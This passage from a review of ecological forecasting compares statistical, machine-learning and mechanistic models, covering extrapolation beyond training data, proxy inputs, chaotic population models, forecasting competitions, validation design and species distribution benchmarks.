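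Species distribution software can override a fitted model's predictions outside the calibration range. Training material from GBIF, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, lists three strategies for these conditions. The software can truncate, treating all such conditions as unsuitable; clamp, reusing the prediction from the edge of the range; or extrapolate the fitted curve. The user chooses whether to clamp.

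Now suppose the species grows best at 20 °C and its growth falls by 4 for every degree above that. True growth at 24 °C is then 4. If growth instead keeps rising as it did below 20 °C, true growth at 24 °C is 28.

| Model or setting | Prediction at 24 °C | Error if growth falls after 20 °C | Error if the rise continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression; GAM with curvature penalty; ReLU network | about 28 | +24 | 0 |
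| Random forest; boosted trees; GAM with slope penalty; any clamped model | about 20 | +16 | −8 |
| GAM with a penalty on the size of the curve | 10 to 20 | +6 to +16 | −18 to −8 |
| Any truncated model | 0 | −4 | −28 |

The division between statistics and machine learning is little help here, since a GAM can be in any of the first three rows and a neural network can make the same predictions as a linear regression. Truncation is the crudest option, but it has the smallest error if there is an optimum. A rigid form helps only when it matches the true response, so the straight line is exactly right in one future and has the largest error in the other.

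A rigid model can also predict poorly once the data include the change. If the record had extended to 22 °C, where growth has dropped to 12, a curvature-penalised GAM could follow the decline and extrapolate it to roughly 4. A straight line fitted to the same record would predict about 23.

The best argument for process-based models is that they give the forecaster a reason to expect one shape rather than another. Suppose a laboratory experiment shows that growth peaks near 20 °C and stops at 25 °C. A modeller who builds those two facts into the equation, with a straight decline between them, predicts 4 at 24 °C without any field observations above 20 °C. The knowledge need not be perfect. If the experiment had wrongly put the upper limit at 27 °C, the prediction would be 8.6, still far better than 20 or 28.

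Epidemiologists make the same argument about lockdowns. *An algebraic formula, deep learning and a novel SEIR-type model* argues that we should not expect a curve fitted to case numbers during a lockdown to hold after the lockdown ends, whereas a model of transmission can still make predictions when circumstances change. However, such a model has many parameters that are hard to estimate from the data.

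In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim than most, arguing that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if its structure is equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. In their account, ReLU networks extrapolate straight lines well because they are made of straight pieces. More data mainly helps a fixed-size network put its bends in the right places. When they fitted small networks to samples of x², increasing the training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error within the training range about eightfold, but the networks still could not follow x² beyond the last bend, where they are straight.

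This seems correct as a condition for being exactly right, but it is too strict as a guide to choosing a forecast. No ecological model meets it, and the example with the misplaced upper limit shows that an approximately correct mechanism can be useful. *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen* (2026), a study of retail pricing, supports a more modest version. Given the right structural information, a simple model was best when its curve could match the customers' true response. When the simulated response had a kink, a more flexible model with the same information did better than the simple ones tested.

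### Stand-ins for the real cause

A model can also fail under change because it relies on the wrong input. Pichler and Hartig show how easily this happens with a simulation in which

Y = 0.5X − 1.5C,

plus noise. C also drives X, with an effect of 1.0, so the two inputs are very highly correlated (above 0.9). They fitted four models to 20 observations, tested them on 480 others, and repeated this 10,000 times.

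The model with both inputs recovered the true effects on average but had the highest test error, with an RMSE of 0.109. The RMSE was 0.107 for a model with X alone, and 0.106 for both a model with C alone and a ridge regression on both inputs. Because X and C move together, the data contain little information about their separate effects, and estimating both adds variance. The X-only model avoids this by using X as a proxy for C. Its coefficient is −1.0, roughly X's true effect of 0.5 plus −1.5 from C, so it has the wrong sign for X's effect even though it predicts slightly better than the model with both inputs.

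The differences in error are tiny, and with far more than 20 observations the causal model would match the others. But an analyst who chose by test error would choose one of the others. Then the link between the inputs breaks. At X = 2 and C = 0 the true value is 1, which the causal model predicts correctly with its average coefficients. The X-only model predicts −2, an error of 3, although the difference in test error was only 0.002. The C-only model predicts 0 and the ridge regression −0.64.

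Elevation is a common stand-in for temperature in ecology. It predicts temperature well on a mountain today, and a plant's upper and lower limits may line up with it. Air cools by roughly 6 °C for every 1,000 m of ascent, so 3 °C of warming would move the plant's preferred temperatures about 500 m uphill. A model based on elevation would still predict the plant's current range.

This argument supports models that include the right causes, which simplicity alone does not ensure. The X-only model is simpler than the causal one and does much worse. A ridge penalty splits the effect of C between C and X, which worsens the prediction at the new point. Nothing in a flexible algorithm favors a cause over a proxy that predicts equally well in the past data.

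### Rivers, rain and smog

Hsieh (2020), in *Improving predictions by nonlinear regression models from outlying input data*, asked why neural networks often did little better than linear regression in the environmental sciences when they had done so well elsewhere. One likely reason was that rainfall and wind speed, unlike the brightness of a pixel, have no upper limit, so a new value can fall far outside the training data.

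Hsieh used six environmental records, none of them ecological: the flow of two Canadian rivers, sediment in a third, rain at Vancouver's airport, wind in Jersey and fine-particle pollution in Beijing. For most of them, Hsieh trained the models on the earlier part of the record and tested them on the later part, then did the reverse. Each neural-network prediction was the average of predictions from 100 small networks, and Hsieh repeated the whole procedure 200 times with different random weights.

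To separate ordinary inputs from outliers, Hsieh measured each test input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data,

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the training inputs and C, here, is their covariance matrix. With a single input, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also picks up unusual combinations. If two inputs have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1 and the point (2, 0) a distance of 4.6, even though neither of its values is extreme. Hsieh counted an input as an outlier if its distance exceeded that of 99% of the training inputs, with a further check to exclude points near the middle of the data. A screen like this would catch the broken correlation in Pichler and Hartig's example, but only if the analyst had measured both inputs.

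On ordinary inputs, the networks had lower errors than linear regression in nearly every case. On outliers, the median difference across the records was close to zero, but the mean difference favoured linear regression because some of the networks' errors were very large.

The worst failure was in Beijing, where accumulated rain reached 223 mm in a July 2012 storm, compared with a maximum of 51.1 mm in the training data. Rain normally lowers particle pollution, and measured pollution did fall. But most of the 100 networks in one run predicted large negative concentrations, which are impossible, and many others predicted large positive ones. These networks had fitted the same data and agreed well enough within its range.

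Linear regression also failed in some cases. In March 2011, the snowpack at the Stave River in British Columbia held the equivalent of 231 mm of water, while the maximum in the training data was 64 mm. The networks greatly overpredicted the river's flow that spring, and the regression underpredicted it. Deep snow means low flow while the weather is cold and high flow once it warms, but the regression had no term for that interaction, so it could capture only the link between deep snow and low flow. In the Jersey wind data, the most extreme inputs were only slightly outside the training range, and the networks did well relative to regression even on the outliers, although there were few of them.

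Hsieh then tried using the network inside the training range and extending its slope in a straight line outside. This prevented most of the worst predictions and tended to give lower errors on outliers than either the network or the regression, though it did not clearly improve on the regression's rank correlation. So the networks had learned something useful about the edge of the data, and most of their worst predictions came from extrapolating along a curve beyond it.

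Hsieh also recommends excluding outliers when comparing linear and nonlinear models, arguing that the comparison is fair only without them. That is reasonable for judging how well each model has learned its training conditions, but a forecaster who expects record temperatures needs to compare the models on the outliers.

The networks in Hsieh's test were unusual in having random hidden-layer weights, and Hsieh notes that other models would extrapolate somewhat differently. Larger networks can extrapolate more conservatively. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied deep networks on eight datasets with high-dimensional inputs, mostly images. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions often drifted towards a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average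 training response. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output came to depend on the network's fixed constants. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to cause errors, and could not say exactly when the pattern holds. Rocha and colleagues later found deep ensembles that made wrong predictions with high confidence far from their training data.

A forecast that drifts back to the average is safer than one that predicts negative pollution. For a species in a warming climate, though, that drift would still tend to pull forecasts towards past conditions.

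### Can a flexible method beat the true equations?

The case for process-based models assumes that ecologists who have the right equations can fit them well enough to forecast. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) challenged that assumption in *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*. They simulated populations from known equations, then fitted those same equations to the simulated data with standard Bayesian methods. The parameter estimates were often far from the true values, and the forecasts were poor.

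Their alternative, state-space reconstruction, finds earlier times when the series followed a path similar to its recent one and forecasts from what happened next, without using equations for the population. It gave the most accurate short-term forecasts, even with a time series for only one of the system's variables. The approach has also succeeded outside simulations. Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that a method from Sugihara's team predicted the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other.

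Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, replied that the fault lay in the fitting. They took the simplest of Perretti and colleagues' four population models, the logistic map,

Nₜ₊₁ = r Nₜ(1 − Nₜ/K),

with a little random noise in the growth and much more in the observations. N is the population size, r the growth rate and K the carrying capacity. With r = 3.7 and K = 1 the dynamics are chaotic. Leaving out the noise, a population that starts at 0.40 and one that starts at 0.41 are still close after five steps, at 0.91 and 0.92. After ten steps they are at 0.53 and 0.83.

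This makes long series treacherous to fit. Let σ be the standard deviation of the population over time. Someone who always forecasts the average has a typical error of σ. Someone who runs the true equation from a slightly wrong starting point eventually gets a series that varies just as much as the real one but is unrelated to it. The variance of the difference is then

σ² + σ² = 2σ²,

so the typical error is √2σ, or about 41% worse than the average. (Averaging many runs of the true equation would bring the error back down to about σ.) A procedure that tries to match all 50 steps of a series can therefore prefer the wrong parameters. In Hartig and Dormann's simulations it chose values of r that were too low and gave a stable population, and it put the real fluctuations down to observation error.

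Hartig and Dormann solved this by cutting the 50 steps into ten pieces of five and fitting each piece with its own unknown starting value. Five steps are too few for the runs to diverge much. The estimates of r became nearly unbiased, and the short-term forecasts were only slightly worse than those from the true parameters. The forecast errors were also smaller than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods, although Hartig and Dormann did not run those methods. They expected the same fix to work for the other three population models but did not test it.

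Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013), in *The "true model" myth*, conceded the logistic case and changed the question. Ecologists never have the true model, they argued, so what matters is how well a slightly wrong one forecasts. They simulated populations from the theta-logistic model,

Nₜ₊₁ = r Nₜ[1 − (Nₜ/K)^θ],

which becomes the logistic map when θ = 1, and fitted the ordinary logistic map with Hartig and Dormann's method. The fitted model tended to describe chaotic populations as stable and forecast them badly, even with no observation error. State-space reconstruction had much lower errors.

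The point is a good one, but the wrong model was fairly different from the right one. Perretti and colleagues used θ = 4, so at half the carrying capacity, crowding reduces growth by 6%, compared with 50% in the logistic map. An ecologist who plotted growth against population size would have a fair chance of noticing the difference.

*Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* gave much the same answer when it returned to the theta-logistic example. Simple Bayesian checks can reveal when a parametric model is likely to fail, and if the model passes, simulations from the fitted model give an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. The paper argued that model-free forecasts had no comparable measure of reliability. Perretti and colleagues had reported that their diagnostics looked fine, but those diagnostics suggested only that the fitting had converged, which can happen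 even when the model is badly wrong.

Later studies have not settled which approach is better. In 2023, *Interpretable, non-mechanistic forecasting using empirical dynamic modeling and interactive visualization* still maintained that a well-tuned model-free method may outperform the correct mechanistic model. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2026) compared one- and two-week-ahead forecasts from 14 autoregressive, statistical and mechanistic models across a wide range of simulated epidemics. No model consistently outperformed the others, and each was the best at some point and the worst at another.

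Petchey and colleagues tested how long the correct equations can forecast a chaotic population. They simulated a population with another standard model, the Ricker model, then forecast it using the same equations with small errors in the parameters and starting values. The correlation between the forecasts and the simulated population fell to nearly zero within 30 generations, and sooner when the errors were larger or when births and deaths involved chance.

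Hartig and Dormann mention transferability as a further advantage of process-based models, but the exchange did not test it. In their simulations, r was the same in the fitting and testing years, so the old record remained a good guide. If warming instead lowered r from 3.7 to 3.2, the logistic map would settle into a regular alternation between about 0.51 and 0.80. A modeller who knew the new value of r could predict this immediately, but one who did not know that r had changed would be no better off than with state-space reconstruction, which would keep matching the population to its chaotic past until enough new years had accumulated.

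## The case that data, inputs and test design matter more than the class of model

Some forecasters argue that which model forecasts better depends mainly on the length of the record, the models' inputs and how the analyst chooses the test data. They therefore think that asking whether machine-learning or statistical models forecast better is a badly posed question. Both explanations so far assume that the question makes sense and that the two kinds of model are distinct classes.

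### What the labels mean

The fullest version of this argument comes from business forecasting. In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) suspect that the distinction between statistical and machine-learning methods is "of a tribal nature". In the studies they criticise, "statistical" mostly means ARIMA and exponential smoothing (a weighted average of past values that gives the most weight to recent ones). "Machine learning" means either neural networks and random forests or everything else. No mathematical property separates the two groups. For instance, exponential smoothing with a damped trend is non-linear, while support vector regression, which usually counts as machine learning, can be linear.

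They find it more useful to ask whether a method is local or global. A local method estimates separate parameters for each time series, while a global method estimates one set of parameters from all of them. With 40 observations from each of 500 lakes, a local model learns from 40 data points and a global model from 20,000, although some of the data from nearby lakes is redundant. A neural network can be used either way without changing its design, so a result for "neural networks" means little unless we know which way they were used.

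They also distinguish data-driven methods, which assume little and need a lot of data, from model-driven methods, which assume a lot and need little data. This brings back much of the old division, since they put neural networks and random forests at the data-driven end and ARIMA at the model-driven end. But it is still more useful than a label, because an analyst can compare how much data a method needs with the size of the data set.

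Environmental statisticians have had a similar debate. In *Assessing predictability of environmental time series with statistical and machine learning models*, Bonas, Datta and colleagues (2025) asked whether their field should discard its classical methods. They compared selected models of both kinds in two case studies, considering forecasting skill, uncertainty and computing time, and discussed the merits of each approach. Two case studies are too few to rank whole classes of model, and the published responses did not rank them. In *Discussion on "Assessing Predictability of Environmental Time Series"*, Newlands and Lyubchich (2025) treated the two approaches as complements and stressed the need to measure what machine learning adds. Maranzano and Parker (2025), also discussing the paper, considered extending the methods to errors whose variance changes and to data that do not follow a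 normal distribution.

### Short population records

*Complexity is costly* (Ward, Holmes and colleagues, 2014) tested 49 forecasting models on 2,379 series of counts and other indices for birds, mammals and fish. Each series had at least 25 consecutive observations. The models forecast the last five values of each series from the population's earlier values alone, without weather or habitat data. To compare errors between volatile fish stocks and stable bird populations, Ward and colleagues divided each error by the average change between successive observations in the training data.

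For birds, mammals and marine fish, no model did much better than repeating the last observation. GAMs and the simplest ARIMA models roughly matched that baseline, while neural networks, random forests, two forms of state-space reconstruction and a linear regression on time did worse. The ranking does not separate statistical models from machine-learning ones, since GAMs and linear regression are both statistical. Ward and colleagues think the regression and the neural networks did badly because their forecasts were not tied directly to the last observation.

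A short calculation shows why even one extra parameter can be too many. Suppose the logarithm of a population changes each year by a constant trend μ plus a random shock with variance σ². An analyst who has seen n yearly changes can estimate μ with variance σ²/n. The expected squared errors h years ahead are then

hσ² + h²μ² if the analyst ignores the trend, and hσ² + h²σ²/n if the analyst estimates it.

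Estimating the trend helps only if |μ| is greater than σ/√n. A 25-year record with the last five years held back leaves 19 annual changes, so with σ = 0.3 the population would have to grow or shrink by more than about 7% a year for the estimate to help. A neural network has many more parameters to estimate from the same 19 changes.

Pink and sockeye salmon, which have regular cycles, were the exception. For them, random forests and one of the reconstruction methods did as well as ARIMA, and better than using the last observation as the forecast. A flexible model can therefore be worthwhile even on a short record if the pattern is strong. Ward and colleagues fitted every model to one population at a time, so their results apply to local models. They note that combining information across series can improve forecasts, but they did not test this.

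### The forecasting competitions

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, reached a similar result with longer records. They compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series, mainly from business and economics. The six most accurate methods were all statistical. For forecasts one month ahead, ARIMA had an average percentage error of 7.2%, compared with 8.2% for the best machine-learning method, a Bayesian neural network, and 8.6% for repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment.

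These numbers also support the view that the class of model is the wrong thing to compare. The worst machine-learning method had an error of 11.7%, so the range of errors among machine-learning methods was more than three times the gap between the best of them and ARIMA. Data preparation also made a large difference. Transforming the data and removing the seasonal cycle reduced a standard neural network's error from 9.2% to 8.0%.

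The networks also had little data to learn from. Makridakis and colleagues trained each one on a single series, with one to five past values as inputs. A standard network with five inputs had 11 hidden units, which meant estimating 78 weights from 63 to 108 months of data. These networks fitted the training data better than ARIMA did but forecast less accurately, as we would expect from overfitting.

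Machine learning did better in later forecasting competitions. Tjøstheim (2025), in *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, reviews M1 to M6, the competitions that Makridakis has organised since the 1980s. Exponential smoothing beat ARIMA in M1, and a simple method related to exponential smoothing won M3, whose results appeared in 2000. M4 had 100,000 series, and Smyl's winning entry combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network. Only one of the ten most accurate methods in M4 was purely statistical, but five entries that used only machine learning did poorly.

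Entrants in M5, whose results appeared in 2022, forecast sales of 3,049 Walmart products, many of which sold nothing on most days. Exponential smoothing did fairly well, but the best machine-learning entries clearly beat it. They used LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, and the winner simply averaged several LightGBM models. M6 covered financial assets, and almost everyone found it hard to beat the market, whatever their method.

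There are at least two explanations for this change. Tjøstheim thinks machine learning does best on noisy series with short intervals between observations, which were rare in the early competitions. Januschowski and colleagues emphasise global training. As evidence, they ran a recurrent network on the M4 data after the contest, with default settings and no exponential smoothing. The network, which some of them had helped to develop, had an error of 11.9%, close to the 11.4% of Smyl's winning entry, even though the pure machine-learning entries had done badly in the contest. The number of series, the noise and the algorithms all changed between M3 and M5, so the competitions cannot show how much each contributed.

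They also leave out a lot that matters to ecologists. Tjøstheim points out that most of the forecasts used only a series' own past, and that scores averaged over thousands of series can hide a few disastrous forecasts. A forecaster of toxic algal blooms may care most about those failures.

### How the choice of test data affects the ranking

Nearby observations tend to be alike, which statisticians call autocorrelation. A random split places test observations among their neighbours in the training data, so the model fills small gaps rather than predicting anything new.

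Suppose the correlation between daily values is ρ from one day to the next and ρᵏ for days that are k days apart. The best linear guess for a missing day between two known ones has

R² = 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²),

while the best linear forecast k days beyond the end of the record has

R² = ρ²ᵏ.

With a day-to-day autocorrelation of ρ = 0.86, estimating a missing day from the days on either side gives an R² of 0.85 without any knowledge of what drives the system. Forecasting gives 0.74 one day ahead but only 0.05 ten days ahead. If an analyst randomly holds back 20% of the days for testing, 96% of those days will have at least one neighbouring day in the training data.

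A model can exploit this even without the date as an input. Soil temperature and soil moisture change slowly, so together they can nearly identify the week. A random forest can isolate that small region of the inputs and predict the week's average response, including the effects of unmeasured causes. A linear regression has only one slope per input, so it can do much less of this. Random splits therefore overstate the accuracy of both kinds of model, but especially that of the flexible one.

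The usual remedy is to hold back whole blocks of data for testing. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, compared several ways to do this for the field gentian, a small plant, in Norway and Sweden. Spatial blocking divides the map into large squares and predicts each group of squares from the others. They estimated that environmental conditions stayed correlated over about 422 km and used blocks of that size, as well as smaller and larger ones. Environmental blocking groups sites with similar climate and soil, wherever they are, and a third method separates the data by both place and period.

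They then checked which cross-validation scores best matched accuracy on held-out records from 1994 to 2002. Scores from the 422 km blocks and the environmental blocks matched best, but the correlations were only about 0.5. Even a well-chosen block test is therefore a rough guide to accuracy in another period, at least for this plant.

For forecasts in time, forward validation is closer to the real task. The analyst trains the model on the early part of the record, predicts the next stretch, adds that stretch to the training data and repeats. The training data never include anything later than the period being predicted.

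*Occurrence Dynamics and Prediction of Coleoptera and Lepidoptera in China* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both a random split and an unseen year. The models used temperature, humidity, wind, sunlight and season to predict daily counts of beetles, and of moths and butterflies, from seven light-trap stations in the city of Rui'an. Under the random split, random forests had an R² of 0.82 for beetles and 0.84 for moths and butterflies, while linear regression and a GAM stayed below 0.25. Not all machine-learning methods did well, as support vector regression had an R² of about −0.01 for both groups.

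When Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on data up to the end of 2022 and tested them on 2023, accuracy generally fell, especially R². The training data covered only 13 months, so every month except December appeared just once. Beetle counts averaged 2.3 a day with a standard deviation of 17.7, so a few outbreaks account for most of the variation. A random split puts some days of an outbreak in the training data and others in the test data, whereas a forecaster has to predict the outbreak before it starts. The researchers therefore treat the high scores as a measure of performance within the record, not as evidence of reliable long-term forecasting.

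Unequal tuning may also have widened the gap. Tuning raised the random forest's R² for beetles by 0.14, nearly as much as the GAM's entire R² of 0.16. The linear regression had no settings to tune and could not represent interactions.

### Sap flow in a desert shrub

Han, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a more detailed comparison in *Sap Flow and Environmental Responses Across Salix psammophila Stand Ages*. For 153 days from May to September 2025, they measured how fast water moved through 54 branches of a willow planted to hold sand in place in northern China. The branches came from three stands, aged 3, 8 and 15 years. The models predicted each stand's daily average flow from eight inputs, including sunlight, soil moisture and air temperature. The correlation between flow on successive days was between 0.82 and 0.91.

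Random forests have a built-in test similar to a random split. Each tree predicts the days missing from its resample, and the combined score is called the out-of-bag R². Each resample contains 63% of the days, so around 86% of the days a tree predicts have a neighbouring day in its training data. For the forward test, Han and colleagues trained on the first 28 days and predicted the next 25, then trained on 53 days and predicted the next 25, and so on up to 128 days. They also tested a linear regression with the same inputs and forward splits.

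| Stand age | Random forest, out-of-bag R² | Random forest, later periods, mean R² | Linear regression, later periods, mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.34 | −1.37 | −0.82 |
| 8 years | 0.30 | −0.79 | −3.50 |
| 15 years | 0.53 | −2.56 | −7.94 |

Every average score on later periods was below zero, so both models did worse on average than predicting the mean flow of the test period. The out-of-bag score was also a misleading guide to later performance, because the 15-year stand scored best within the record and worst on later periods. Adding the previous day's flow as an input raised none of the averages above zero.

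The fall in R² probably exaggerates the rise in error, though. The out-of-bag score measures errors relative to variation over the whole season, while the forward score measures them relative to variation over 25 days. In the 15-year stand, average flow dropped from 0.0247 kg per hour in May to 0.0131 in June, but the standard deviation within June was only 0.0006. A forecast that matched June's ups and downs perfectly but was 0.0012 too high every day would be off by about 9%, yet its R² would be −3. R² also uses the mean of the test period as its baseline, which is hard to beat because nobody could have known it in advance.

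The random forests clearly failed to predict the level of flow in later periods, but R² alone does not show how serious the failure was. Comparison with a persistence forecast and errors reported in kilograms per hour would have made this easier to judge. The study also covers only one season and one stand of each age, so it provides stronger evidence about how to validate models than about willows in general.

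### Accurate rankings from the wrong response curves

A model can also pass a test because the score measures the wrong thing. AUC measures only how well the model ranks occupied sites above empty ones (discrimination), not how closely its response curve matches the species' real response (functional accuracy).

Suppose a species becomes more common with every extra degree across the surveyed sites. Any model whose predictions rise with temperature ranks those sites in the same order and so has the same AUC, however steep its curve is and whatever it predicts at temperatures above those surveyed.

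In a 2020 simulation study, Warren and colleagues found that a model can have good discrimination without a correct response curve. Santini, Benítez-López and colleagues (2021) cite that work in *Assessing the reliability of species distribution projections in climate change research* when they warn that a model can usefully predict a species' present distribution from relationships that are wrong. They argue that the relationships have to be realistic for a forecast under different conditions.

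Santini and colleagues simulated 50 species, so they knew each one's true distribution both now and in 2050. Six climate variables determined where a species could live. They fitted a regression, MaxEnt and a random forest under 500 combinations of settings, varying the number of records, the choice of climate variables and the bias in where observers had looked. Testing the models on random splits of the data generally overestimated their true accuracy, especially for the future, and testing on spatial blocks gave closer estimates.

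Adding climate variables unrelated to the species slightly raised the accuracy estimated from random splits but lowered the true accuracy of future projections. The number of records was one of the strongest influences on true accuracy, but it had little effect on the random-split estimate for random forests. An analyst who relied on that estimate would have little reason to collect more data and some reason to add irrelevant inputs.

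All three algorithms showed similar patterns, which is good evidence that the data and the test can matter more than the class of model. But ecologists have been slow to change how they test their models. Santini and colleagues reviewed 92 papers from 2015 to 2019 that projected species' ranges to another period, and found that 94% validated their models with random splits and only 3% with spatially separate data.

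Testing on spatial blocks can also misestimate a model's accuracy. When the simulated records were plentiful and unbiased and the inputs were correct, random splits estimated accuracy roughly correctly, while blocks underestimated it. When observers had sampled only part of the species' climate range, blocks still overestimated accuracy because every block shared the same bias.

### Differences that remain in a fair test

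The class of model still matters. With the same inputs and forward splits, the random forests in the willow study had higher average scores than linear regression for two of the three stands, and higher scores in 10 of the 15 test periods. This is partly because the forests avoided very low scores. Linear regression had an R² below −12 in three periods, while the forests never fell below −6.4. A regression can predict flows far outside the record, which a forest cannot do, and a better test design made this difference visible.

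M5 is stronger evidence because its entrants all had the same sales data and forecast the same later period, so the advantage of boosted trees cannot be due to a random split.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, since the amount of data affects each class differently. Take a rigid model with a squared bias of 0.2 and 3 parameters, and a flexible one with a squared bias of 0.02 and the equivalent of 30 parameters. If the noise variance is 1 and there are n independent observations, their expected errors, leaving out the noise, are roughly

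0.2 + 3/n and 0.02 + 30/n.

The rigid and flexible models have equal errors at n = 150. With 40 observations, the rigid model's error is 0.28 and the flexible model's is 0.77, while with 1,000 observations the errors are 0.20 and 0.05. Neither class is better in general, but at almost any given sample size one of them is better, sometimes by a lot.

The same calculation shows how autocorrelation can make a data set seem more informative than it is. A thousand daily readings from one lake may contain no more information than 100 independent ones, in which case the rigid model should forecast better. Splitting the readings randomly into training and test sets would hide this, because the flexible model can score well by reproducing values from neighbouring days in the training set.

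## Does flexibility win when conditions stay familiar?

Flexible models should be most likely to outperform statistical models when new conditions resemble the old ones. But if data and test design matter more than the class of model, the difference between classes should be small even under familiar conditions, compared with the effect of data preparation and model fitting. Benchmarks of species distribution models allow this comparison because they score many methods on the same species.

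### Species distribution benchmarks up to 2022

*Predictive performance of presence-only species distribution models* (Valavi, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 versions of 13 methods on 225 species of plants, birds, mammals and reptiles in six regions, including Switzerland, New Zealand and Ontario. The training data were mostly casual records, from 5 to 5,822 per species. Such records show where people have found a species but not where it is absent, so the models compared them with 50,000 random background points from the same region. The test data came from separate surveys of the same regions, which recorded both presences and absences. Some test sites may have been close to the training records, which Valavi and colleagues acknowledge could favour methods that fit the data tightly.

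A generalised linear model (GLM) with linear and squared terms had an average AUC of 0.705, compared with 0.719 for a generalised additive model (GAM) and 0.730 for a random forest. Boosted trees and MaxEnt were also among the top performers. An average of five models, including a lasso regression and a GAM, performed best.

Valavi and colleagues conclude that nonparametric methods that can control their complexity generally outperform traditional regression. But several machine-learning methods did badly. XGBoost scored below most of the regressions, although the differences were small and the researchers could not search all its settings for 225 species. The two worst methods were a support vector machine and a random forest, both with default settings.

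The default random forest had an AUC of only 0.648. The forest that scored 0.730 used the same algorithm and data, but each of its trees drew only as many background points as there were records of the species. Suppose a species has 100 records, and half of them come from a climate zone that covers 2% of the region. That zone also contains about 1,000 of the 50,000 background points, so even in the best habitat they outnumber the records by 20 to 1. A tree grown to full depth then overfits by splitting until it isolates single records. If each tree instead draws 100 records and 100 background points, the zone contains about 50 records and 2 background points, and one or two splits are enough to classify it as good habitat.

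This change raised the AUC by 0.082, more than three times the gap between the better forest and the GLM. The change also rebalances the data, so it doesn't test complexity control alone. However, a related method whose trees stop growing earlier also did much better than the default forest, with similar settings.

Better fitting also improved regression. In a 2006 study of nearly the same data, the GAM had an AUC of 0.700. This later rose to 0.719, an increase that Valavi and colleagues attribute to newer software because using more background points made no difference. The increase is larger than the remaining gap between the GAM and the random forest.

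An earlier comparison was less favourable to flexible methods. In *A comprehensive evaluation of predictive performance of 33 species distribution models* (2019), Norberg, Abrego and colleagues tested 33 variants of 15 models on five sets of survey data, covering Nordic birds, British butterflies, Australian herbs, American trees and the vegetation of northern Norway. Each set had 1,200 sites and between 50 and 242 species. To test familiar conditions, they trained the models on a random half of the sites, or on 150 sites from that half, and predicted the other half. In harder tests, the training sites differed in environment from the sites being predicted. Predictions were much worse in these tests, but generally the same models did well.

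Most of the best models were forms of regression. The overall winner was a Bayesian regression that uses site locations and models all the species together, so that data on common species can improve predictions for rare ones. A neural network was among the five best kinds of model, but random forests and boosted trees were not. Norberg and colleagues combined standardised scores for accuracy, ranking and calibration, so their overall result shows the order of the models but not the differences in AUC between them.

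Some of their models differed in only one feature. Adding interactions between environmental conditions made predictions worse in all three pairs that tested it. A GAM did about as well as an ordinary regression, so more flexible curves brought little benefit. Shrinkage explained more of the differences between models than any other feature the researchers classified, but its benefit depended on the species. In one pair, adding a lasso penalty improved the regression's predictions across all species but worsened them for common species alone.

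The number of records probably explains much of the disagreement with Valavi and colleagues. The median herb in the Australian data occurred at 1.8% of sites, or about 11 of 600 training sites and 3 of 150. Three occurrences are too few to estimate an interaction. Norberg and colleagues had also condensed as many as 38 environmental variables into three to five inputs, which left a tree-based method less to search through. Valavi and colleagues similarly found that most of the complex methods lost more accuracy than regression did on species with fewer than 30 records, although the random forest with balanced sampling was an exception.

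### Larger data sets and pretrained networks

Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran a much larger test, with 5,771 plant species. They started with 52 environmental inputs and almost 90 million plant records from GBIF, and used 53,336 vegetation plots to tune and test the models. They kept training records even when these came from the same square kilometre as a test plot, so the models were tested under very familiar conditions.

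The random forest again performed best, with an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.840 for the GLM and 0.838 for the GAM. Arens and colleagues suggest that the GLM and GAM did poorly because they cannot capture complex non-linear relationships well. But the GAM can fit more kinds of curve than the GLM and still scored slightly lower, so the random forest's advantage more likely came from interactions, which it had enough data to estimate.

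A single neural network trained on all the species at once initially did worse than every other method, with an AUC of 0.833. Arens and colleagues raised this to 0.858 by merging records from the same square kilometre, limiting the influence of common species, enlarging the network and changing the loss function. The larger network added only 0.003. Most of the gain from the new loss function came from the choice of places to treat as absences. The network scored 0.801 with random places but 0.855 with places where people had recorded other plants, because those places reflect the same tendency of observers to record near roads and towns. This difference of 0.054 is nearly three times the gap between the GLM and the random forest.

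Arens and colleagues conclude that the network is most useful for seldom-recorded species. But when they divided the species into four groups, the network beat the random forest only for seldom-recorded species in well-surveyed regions, and only by 0.002.

*A Niche in the Machine* (Dinnage and Warren, 2026) tested TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial data tables, on the species that Valavi and colleagues had used, plus one more. TabPFN can predict where a new species occurs from that species' records without being retrained. In its default form, it did no better than established methods. Further training on species from the benchmark raised its AUC to 0.762. It scored 0.763 on 67 species left out of this training, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

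| Method | AUC in Dinnage and Warren | AUC in Arens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | not tested | 0.840 |
| GAM | 0.717 | 0.838 |
| MaxEnt | 0.724 | 0.845 |
| Boosted trees | 0.724 | 0.852 |
| Random forest | 0.727 | 0.859 |
| Neural network, before adaptation | 0.720 | 0.833 |
| Neural network, after adaptation | 0.762 | 0.858 |

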